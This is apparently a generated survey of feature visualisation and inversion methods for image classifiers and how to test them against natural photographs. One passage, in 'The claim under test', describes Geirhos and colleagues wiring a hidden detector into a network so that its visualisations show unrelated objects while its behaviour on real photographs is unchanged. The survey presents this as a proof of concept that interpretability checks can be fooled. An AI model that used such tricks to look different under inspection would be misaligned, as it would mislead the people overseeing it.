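# Evaluating feature visualisation methods for neural networks against natural reference images

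## What feature visualisation claims and how natural images test it

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher picks a part of the network and generates an image that either activates it strongly or reproduces its response to a photograph. The researcher then interprets the image as showing what that part detects or retains. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a score for each category in a fixed list. The generated images can be vivid, and many intuitions about how vision networks work are based on them. Researchers can check those intuitions against real photographs that have a similar effect on the same network.

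### One photograph in a classifier

CaffeNet is a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. The first layer passes a set of small filters over the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the network replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is an activation, and the element that outputs it is a neuron. Each filter gives one neuron per position, and together these neurons form a channel, a map of where in the photograph the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers work in much the same way on the outputs of earlier ones, up to the last layer, which has one neuron for each category. If the network classifies the photograph correctly,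 the neurons for cats have the highest activations in that layer.

The filters in later layers respond to more elaborate features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier and the one usually studied in this literature. They found detectors for edges and curves in its early layers, and for wheels and floppy ears in later ones.

A "unit" is whatever part of a network someone has chosen to visualise. It can be a neuron, a channel, or a direction, which is a weighted mix of the neurons in one layer. For example, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made a direction by adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, and visualising it produced a black-and-white mosaic.

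The usual way to generate such an image is gradient ascent on the pixels. The computer starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation $a$, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises $a$, and repeats. Each step is $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\partial a(x_t)/\partial x_t$, where $x$ is the image and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.

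### What drives a unit, and what a layer keeps

A visualisation can show what drives a given unit or what a layer keeps of a given photograph. Activation maximisation does the first by searching for an input that makes the unit's activation as high as possible. The result need not resemble any particular photograph. Inversion does the second by producing an image that gives the same pattern of activations across the whole layer as the photograph does. If several reconstructions from a photograph of a cat all contain the cat but put it in different places, the layer has kept the cat but lost its position.

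Both searches have many possible answers. A pre-image is any input that a network maps to a given activation pattern. If $\Phi$ is the function from images to the layer's activations and $\Phi_0$ is the target pattern, the pre-images are all the $x$ with $\Phi(x) = \Phi_0$, and there are usually a great many. CaffeNet turns 154,587 numbers into 1,000, so its output cannot keep every image distinct. Its ReLU units also set every negative sum to zero, and training pushes a classifier to disregard differences, such as viewpoint and lighting, that do not change what the object is. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) shows four different reconstructions of one photograph, all from the same 1,000 numbers in the last layer of a classifier. An inverted image is therefore one of many possible pre-images, and which one the search finds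 depends on the starting noise and the rules of the search as well as on the network.

Many pre-images are unrecognisable to people. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) maximised CaffeNet's bell pepper neuron without constraining the image. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but it looked like noise to people. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that a classifier is essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images it was trained on, because training hasn't fixed how it should respond there. They therefore looked for natural (that is, natural-looking) pre-images by adding an image prior, which is a constraint or trained generator that steers the search towards realistic images.

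### From digits to photographs

The idea of a preferred stimulus comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Researchers had tried related searches on early neural networks, but the modern literature usually starts with Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, who introduced activation maximisation under that name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does.

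Erhan and colleagues first considered collecting the real images with the highest activations, but they had no way to decide how many to keep or how to combine them, and it was hard to see which part of an image was responsible. So they searched all possible inputs of a fixed overall magnitude for the one that produced the highest activation. Their networks were small, trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. The search worked better than they had expected, with most of nine random starting points leading to roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single pattern. They said they had no objective measure for comparing activation maximisation with the two other visualisation methods they tried, and judged by eye.

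Over the next decade others scaled the method up to photographs. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the category neurons of a large convolutional network in 2013. Mahendran and Vedaldi published their first inversions in 2015, and in the same year Google researchers produced the DeepDream images, which maximise a whole layer at once. Noise was a constant obstacle, and in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert remarked that most notable papers in the field presented a new way of constraining the image as one of their main points. The standard for judging results changed much less. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the results of competing methods in 2019, they favoured the one with the most natural colours and structure, and conceded that this judgement was subjective.

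### The claim under test

Meanwhile, researchers had come to expect more from the method than a "first-order representation". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that optimisation can show "what a model is really looking for", though they added that visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) collected such statements in *Don't trust your eyes* and identified a shared expectation that the synthetic image should explain how the network processes natural input.

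This claim can be tested in two ways. If it is true, a person who has seen a unit's visualisation should be able to predict which new photographs will activate the unit. The visualisation should also have high path similarity with photographs of what it supposedly depicts, meaning that both produce similar activations in the layers leading up to the unit. If a visualisation strongly activated the cat neuron through quite different neurons from those a cat photograph activates, it would be a poor account of how the network recognises cats.

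Such checks are needed even when the image plainly looks like a cat, because researchers build in much of that resemblance. They use an image prior to make the output more natural, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that with a strong prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

Geirhos and colleagues went further and built networks whose visualisations are legible and wrong. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation, which is easy, since the two look different at every stage of the search. Then they wired up a new unit:

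$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

where $k$ is a number larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, the left-hand term vanishes and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation $E = 0$, the right-hand term vanishes and $A$ equals $D$. The unit responds to feathers in every real photograph, and its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, so that each category displayed the image belonging to some other category, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet only slipped from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, in a network called ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical at no cost in accuracy.

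An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a circuit like this, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It shows that a clear image can be completely unrelated to the unit's behaviour on photographs, so the image's clarity is not evidence about that behaviour. A similar problem arises in ordinary networks. Two functions can share a maximum and differ almost everywhere else, and synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so the visualisation comes from a range of the unit's response that real inputs seldom reach.

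Natural references are real images, not made for the test, whose activations are high or match the target. They are useful for testing the claim because they are samples of the inputs it is about. They have also done well as explanations, since people in experiments have predicted activations better from natural images than from synthetic ones. But if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, it is unclear from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A synthetic image has an advantage here because everything in it arose from the search. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert defend optimisation because it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. A disagreement between the two kinds of image therefore needs explaining before concluding that the synthetic one is wrong.

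### Neurons with several meanings

The unit itself is a common source of disagreement between visualisations and natural images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a neuron in InceptionV1, number 55 in layer mixed4e, whose visualisations showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One image cannot represent a mixed unit, so if a single run of activation maximisation on this neuron produces a cat's face and half of the top photographs show car bonnets, the mismatch will wrongly look like a failure of the method.

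The standard explanation for why a neuron's top images look unrelated is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network with more features than neurons can give each feature one of these slightly overlapping directions, which works reasonably well as long as few features are present at once. Each neuron then takes part in many features, so its top images show a mix of them.

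If that is right, directions are better units than neurons, and the difficulty is finding them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for the purpose. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) it takes the 768 activations that a vision network produces for one patch of an image, converts them into 8,192 new numbers, and from those tries to rebuild the original 768. Training minimises

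$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(|z|)$$

where $x$ is here the original activation vector, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt one and $z$ the vector of 8,192 numbers. The left-hand term, a mean squared error, penalises a bad reconstruction, and the right-hand one penalises activity in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The cheapest solution describes each patch with a handful of active components. Each component corresponds to a direction in the original layer, and that direction is a sparse autoencoder feature.

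Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of that network, where earlier researchers had catalogued a family of curve-detecting neurons with gaps in it. Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled gaps and that inspecting single neurons had not revealed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the approach to newer image encoders, models that combine images with text, and image generators. These features can be visualised on the same principle as neurons, because a feature's activation is still a function of the pixels, computed through two networks instead of one. *SALVE* (2025) describes ordinary activation maximisation from random noise with a sparse autoencoder feature as the target.

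The cat-and-car neuron is central to a current dispute over whether neurons are as tangled as this account supposes. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars share. They cited its visualisation as proof, which showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Nick Cammarata, who co-authored that paper, had changed his mind by October 2026. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now holds that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Natural images could help decide between these readings. Photographs of V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars should activate the neuron if the newer reading is right, and should mostly fail to if the older one is.

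In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes a wider argument, which he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that InceptionV1's late layers were messy because of faults in its architecture, made worse by weak tools, and that superposition had little to do with it. He retrained the network with an improved architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Chris Potts of Stanford University has called the essay little more than a hunch.

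The supporting evidence from other groups concerns language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, allow that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. None of this settles which unit to use when evaluating a vision network today, so it is safer to treat the choice of unit as an assumption and check each unit for more than one kind of preferred image.

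### The order of an evaluation

After choosing the unit, the evaluator makes the visualisation and records the objective, the starting noise and the image prior, because these determine which of the many possible images results. The evaluator then selects natural reference images, ideally by a rule fixed before seeing how well they agree with the synthetic image, since a large dataset will nearly always contain a few images that happen to match well. The two kinds of image can be compared by measuring how similar the network's activations are at each layer, or by asking human participants to predict the unit's response from one kind or the other. A poor match may result from the method, the references or a unit that responds to several different features. A good match supports the visualisation only for the kinds of photograph compared.

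## Generating an image that maximises a unit's activation

Most versions of activation maximisation require the image to look natural in some respect as well as to activate the unit strongly. They combine the two aims in one formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here $a(x)$ is again the unit's activation for an image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that rises as the image becomes less natural by some measure. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and with $\lambda = 0$ the search is unconstrained. "Arg max" means the image for which the bracketed quantity is highest, and $x^*$ is that image.

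### The search loop

The loop is the gradient ascent from the previous section with the penalty included, and it usually starts from random noise. At each step, a forward pass through the network as far as the unit gives the activation, and a backward pass through the same layers gives its gradient. The computer calculates the penalty's gradient as well, and updates the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\left(\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

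where $\epsilon$ is again the step size and $t$ counts the steps. The search ends after a fixed number of updates, or once the activation reaches a chosen level. At best it finds a local maximum, meaning an image that no small change would improve, and a different start can lead to a different one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), a recent account of the basic method, leaves both the step size and the number of updates to the researcher.

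The activation to be maximised must be a single number, but a channel outputs a whole map of values, so the researcher must pick one position or combine them all. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, add 0.3 times the highest value in the map to 0.7 times the average, counting negative values as zero. They found this more stable than using the highest value alone, and less prone to repetitive textures.

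To visualise a category, the researcher can maximise either the neuron's raw score or the probability that the network calculates from all the scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images from raw scores, and in *Feature Visualization* they suggest that the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to make the other categories less likely. But a high raw score may not be specific to the category. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the neuron for the hartebeest, an African antelope, will probably activate the impala neuron too. They recommend maximising the probability to find out what is unique to a unit. The raw score is better for finding out what activates the unit at all.

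### Noise and the first remedies

An unconstrained search produces noise partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that changing any one of CaffeNet's 154,587 input values by 0.01 changes the activation by only 0.0001, and that these effects add up. If the search shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the activation, the activation rises by about 15, although no single pixel changes visibly.

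The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many filters move across the image in steps of two or more pixels, so some pixels fall under more filter positions than others and have larger gradients. *Feature Visualization* shows that each layer with such filters leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

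The simplest remedy is a smoothness penalty. A common one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

*SALVE* combines a penalty on large pixel values with total variation, which is zero for a plain grey image and very high for random noise. Other researchers blur the image slightly at every step, which also suppresses fine detail. Both approaches weaken real edges along with the noise, so the image may look softer than the pattern the unit responds to.

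Smoothness only affects how neighbouring pixels relate, so a smooth image can still contain separate pieces of an object. In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues collected, images for the bell pepper neuron often contained several scattered pieces of pepper. It is unclear why. CaffeNet may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or adding more patches of shiny green skin may have been an easier way to increase the neuron's activation.

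Another remedy is to shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each update. The search then maximises the average activation over these transformations, so noise that activates the unit only at one exact alignment adds little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This method favours patterns that still activate the unit after small shifts and rotations, even if the unit is generally sensitive to such changes.

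### Fourier space and MACO

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency (how fine its stripes are), a magnitude (how strong they are) and a phase (where they fall). The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels into numbers describing these waves, and its inverse $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts them back. The search adjusts the wave numbers $z$ instead of the pixels:

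$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $w$ is a fixed set of weights, larger for low frequencies, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A single step can now change a broad area, which would otherwise require thousands of pixels to move together. The colours need similar treatment, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured this tendency in the training images and converted the colours into components that vary independently.

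In theory, this change of coordinates affects only the path of the search, since every image is still available and has the same activation as before. In practice, the resulting images look quite different. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different maxima. An evaluator should therefore treat them as part of the image prior, especially as the colour conversion comes from real photographs.

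Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this recipe works poorly on newer networks. They used it to make ten images for each ImageNet category from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

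Their solution, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|$$

Here $r$ is the average magnitude at each frequency across a set $\mathcal{D}$ of natural images, such as ImageNet, and $\varphi$ holds the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase. Adjusting only the phases halves the number of variables and removes the need for $\lambda$. They used 256 steps, with faint random noise and random crops covering about a quarter of the image. They also averaged the pixel gradients over the search to make a transparency map, which fades out areas that had little effect on the unit's activation.

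MACO did better than the older recipe on image metrics and with human participants. It gives every picture the average photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail, whatever the unit responds to. If a unit responds to unusually fine texture, the search can't add more fine detail than $r$ allows. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that exposing a misleading cue in a network may require images that depart from the natural spectrum. VITAL, a 2025 method, also uses the statistics of real images, but takes them from the network's activations.

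### Generators as priors

A stronger constraint is to have a second network draw the image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its developers had trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations in one of CaffeNet's late layers, and to make the results hard to distinguish from real photographs. The search adjusts the code $h$:

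$$h^* = \arg\max_h\,[\,a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert\,]$$

The gradient passes back from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. A small change to the code alters the whole picture coherently, so the resulting images tend to show complete objects. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each entry of the code within a range based on real images.

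These pictures looked much more realistic than earlier ones, which raised the question of how much of the realism came from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. They shuffled the quarters of the altered photographs for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. Using the same generator, they found that the images for neurons of altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. The generator could therefore produce unnatural features when a network had learned them.

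Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check on a school bus neuron whose pictures didn't show a whole bus. Only 2% of the school bus photographs in the training set showed the bus in a standard view. They moved those photographs into a separate category and trained a new network, and the pictures for the new category's neuron showed entire buses with wheels and windows. The original pictures therefore lacked that structure because of what the original neuron had learned.

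These controls are good, but they show only that some features pass through the generator. Pictures were worse for networks whose architecture differed from CaffeNet's, and the method drew human and animal faces badly. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

Different starting points also tended to give almost the same picture. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, it was always a close-up against a green background, much like the real photographs with the highest activations. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, responded by treating the search as a way of drawing varied samples:

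$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\,(D(h_t) - h_t) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log p(c \mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + \text{noise}$$

$D$ is a network trained to remove noise from codes, so the $\epsilon_1$ term moves the code towards more typical ones. The $\epsilon_2$ term raises the probability of category $c$, and the noise keeps the search moving between different codes. A separately trained $D$ barely improved the variety of the results. Using the generator itself to remove the noise, by turning the code into an image and the image back into a code, made the results more diverse.

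More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffexplainer* (2024) uses one that takes a text prompt, and searches for the prompt whose image maximises the unit. The prompt consists partly of adjustable lists of numbers that take the place of words. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for actual words instead. (Activation maximisation also works on diffusion models themselves, as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) demonstrates.)

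### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues argue that hand-made constraints distort the results and that text prompts lose information. Their method, EnergyDPS, instead generates a set of images that activate a unit to a given level on average and whose distribution is as close as possible to that of ordinary photographs.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images, and $q(x)$ its probability in the new collection. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over images drawn from $q$, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The task is to minimise this distance while keeping the average activation at or above a level $m$. At the solution, $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ equals $\beta a(x)$ plus a constant, which gives

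$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ increases with $m$.

Suppose that 90% of photographs give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give it 5 and 1% give it 10. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shares become 25.9%, 31.5% and 42.6%. Strongly activating images are now the most common, but moderate ones still appear, whereas a search for the maximum would show only the strongest. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues found that images at lower activations showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, while images at higher activations showed a tennis ball. A single maximal image would have suggested that the feature responded only to balls.

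To draw such images, EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model as a stand-in for $p$. At each step, the model estimates the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ hidden in the current noisy image $x_i$, and takes its normal denoising step to reach $x'_{i-1}$. The computer then measures the unit's activation on the estimate and shifts the result slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}\,a(\hat{x}_0)$$

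where $\zeta_i$ is a step size. This needs no extra training for each unit, but it is an approximation. Exact sampling would require a correction at each noise level that is generally impossible to calculate, and the shift replaces it. Zhou and colleagues also turn the shift off whenever the activation exceeds a cap, which is a further departure from the formula.

They argue against hand-made constraints by noting that maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. Using the penalty therefore implicitly assumes that the probability of a natural image is proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. With total variation as the penalty, the most natural image would be a blank one. They also object to looking for a single maximum, because the most probable point in a large space can be very unlike a typical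 one. For example, if 154,587 values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of one, the most probable outcome is all zeros, but typical outcomes lie about 393 units away.

Text prompts confine the search to images that some prompt can produce, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this can only increase the distance from natural images at a given activation. The same is true of any restriction, but the increase may be large for the many units in the middle of a network that respond to textures and shapes that are hard to put into words. Images that depict different things can also activate a feature about equally. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided images towards both a feature and a written description of a great white shark. As they gave the description more weight, the content changed markedly while the feature's activation stayed at about 16 to 18.

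One test of EnergyDPS used a version of DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta, and 100 random features found with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Each method was adjusted to reach a similar activation. The average was 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS, so adjustable prompts could activate the features. DEXTER, whose prompts are made of real words, reached only 1.4 on a feature where the other methods reached about 15.

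Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common concept, without knowing which method had made them. The people gave EnergyDPS about 2.9 on average, and MACO and DiffExplainer about 2 each. They disagreed about the size of the difference; for example, one gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, and another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. Nobody checked whether the concepts predicted the features' responses to new photographs.

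The diffusion model also influences the result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. That was still above MACO's 0.42, even though most of the features presumably had nothing to do with faces. A high score may therefore mostly reflect how well the generator produces realistic images. Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on their hardware, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

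### Starting from a photograph

All these methods describe a unit in general, but sometimes the question is why it responded to a particular photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that starts the search from the photograph and exaggerates whatever in it raises the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[\,a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert\,\big]$$

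Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $f_\ell$ gives the activations in a hidden layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. Each step averages over 16 random draws of $\tau$, and the search usually runs in Fourier space. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph.

If $\lambda$ is too small, new objects appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, almost nothing changes. Measuring the difference in the early layers gave the best results. Measuring it in pixels allows only faint patterns, and measuring it in a late layer allows distortions.

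The method can mislead when the photograph has nothing to do with the unit. An iguana photograph strongly inhibited the school bus neuron in InceptionV1, yet accentuating that neuron added bus-like features to the picture. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, *Feature Accentuation* adds a mask that shows only the areas where the original photograph contributed to the activation. The mask's scale is based on many photographs, so it can hide the whole picture if nothing in it was relevant.

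Accentuated images had higher path similarity with photographs of the target category than those photographs had with one another. The method accounts for some of this similarity, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps the hidden activations close to that photograph's. In a separate test, human participants chose which of two images would strongly activate a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated image, 55.9% after seeing the photographs with the highest activations, and 50.3% with no explanation. The reported advantage is statistically significant ($p = 0.021$), but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead over photographs is weak evidence that accentuated images are more helpful.

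### Several images for one unit

One image isn't enough to represent a unit such as the cat-and-car neuron, but repeating the search from new noise often gives the same result. One solution is to generate several images together and penalise similarity between them. *Feature Visualization* does this by comparing which channels are active together in each image. For one neuron in InceptionV1, an ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. But the penalty can also introduce irrelevant details, and it doesn't cleanly separate the patterns that activate a unit.

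Another approach is to sort the photographs that activate the unit into groups and start a search from the average image of each group. *PURE* (2024) offers a way to find the units that need this. For each of 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50, it takes the 100 photographs with the highest activations, describes each one with CLIP (a model that gives similar images similar lists of numbers), and splits them into two groups. For most neurons, the photographs within each group were more alike than the full set, and for a few hundred the difference was large. One neuron appeared to have three meanings, so two groups were not enough.

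If the search starts from an average of several photographs, the resulting image will partly resemble them. The evaluator should then compare it with different photographs, or the test will partly measure the effect of the starting image. The same precaution applies to feature accentuation.

EnergyDPS produces several images without a special penalty, because each run draws a new sample. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare 100 random neurons with 100 sparse autoencoder features, and had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept. By their threshold, 74% of the features passed, compared with 28% of the neurons. This suggests that neurons in that encoder need several pictures more often than the features do, although GPT-5.4 was the only rater.

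### What the evaluator should record

The name of a method is not enough to reproduce an image. Fel and colleagues ran MACO for 256 steps, for example, while Zhou and colleagues ran it for 1,000 when they used it as a baseline. A usable record covers:

- **Objective:** the layer and unit, how a channel's map became one number, and whether the search maximised a raw score or a probability.
- **Prior:** the penalty and its weight, the random transformations, the coordinates of the search, and any generator with its training data and guidance strength.
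- **Seeds:** the starting noise or photograph, the number of runs, and how the evaluator chose which images to show.
- **Stopping point:** the number of steps and the final activation.

The evaluator should record the image's final activation, because methods are easier to compare when their images activate the unit equally. The evaluator should also record how the settings were chosen. If someone tried many settings and kept the best-looking image, its natural appearance is partly a result of that selection.

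A stronger prior usually makes the image look more natural, but less of the image can be attributed to the network. It can also lower the activation. When Fel and colleagues weakened MACO's prior by removing its transparency map, crops and noise one after another, the category's raw score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the images moved further from real photographs of the category.

With a generator, the evaluator can estimate how much of an image's content comes from the prior by also producing images without guidance from the unit. Zhou and colleagues did this for one feature, with 2,000 images per setting. The unguided images had an average activation close to zero, and the guided images differed steadily more from them as the activation rose to 16. Anything equally common in both sets probably comes from the generator, even if it seems to fit the unit well.

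## Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

In inversion, the target pattern $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ comes from a photograph $x_0$. The result is easier to check than an image from activation maximisation, because the photograph is a natural reference whose activations the evaluator knows. But other images also produce $\Phi_0$, so a reconstruction can be correct without looking like the photograph.

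### Searching for a natural pre-image

The oldest approach is to search for the image

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\left[\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)\right]$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the image's activations and the target, divided by the target's squared norm. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the image's activations are all zero. $R$ is a prior penalty with weight $\lambda$, as in activation maximisation.

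Mahendran and Vedaldi built $R$ from a penalty on extreme pixel values and a penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Ordinary total variation, which doesn't square the differences, left isolated spikes in the image. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. The search always started from random noise, so the activations were its only information about the photograph.

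With a weak prior, the researchers reduced the matching error to 10–20% at every layer of AlexNet, which is nearly identical to CaffeNet, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. To test whether this error was small enough, they checked whether the network put each reconstruction in the same category as its photograph. With a prior suited to the layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. They also ran 24 searches from different noise for each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest prior, the searches reached nearly identical errors, so the differences between the reconstructions mostly reflected information the layer discards rather than searches getting stuck.

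The first few layers gave almost exact copies of the photograph. In a deeper network, VGG-VD-16, reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer had their legs in different positions, and those from a layer near the output contained several copies of the bird or its parts. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured success in activations and not in pixels because they wanted images that differ from the photograph. (Researchers call an image that matches a photograph's activations, but may look quite different, a model metamer.)

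In a small study, 13 people chose which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. They preferred images made with some prior at every layer tested, and with a strong prior at very deep layers. But a strong prior made the match much worse in early layers, so no single setting is correct.

### Decoders trained to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion. For each layer of CaffeNet, they trained a decoder $g$ on the ImageNet photographs $x_i$ to minimise

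$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - g(\Phi(x_i))\rVert^2$$

A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for a search. The decoder also works when the gradients of $\Phi$ are unavailable.

The objective has a side effect. Suppose that a pixel is black (0) in half the photographs with a certain activation pattern and white (1) in the other half. Predicting either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives 0.25. The best decoder therefore outputs the average of all the natural images that fit the pattern:

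$$g^*(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,]$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox used this to interpret the results, since the image is sharp where the activations determine the content and blurry where they don't. But an average of several pre-images is generally not a pre-image itself, and the network may respond quite differently to it.

The two methods gave different results for the last layers of the network. The decoders produced blurry images with the right colours and rough positions, even from the 1,000 category scores. The searches produced sharper images but lost colour and position. Colour probably affects these activations only slightly, so a wrongly coloured image matches them almost as well as a correctly coloured one, but a decoder trained on a whole dataset can still pick up the faint statistical trace. Information missing from a reconstruction may therefore still be present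 in the layer.

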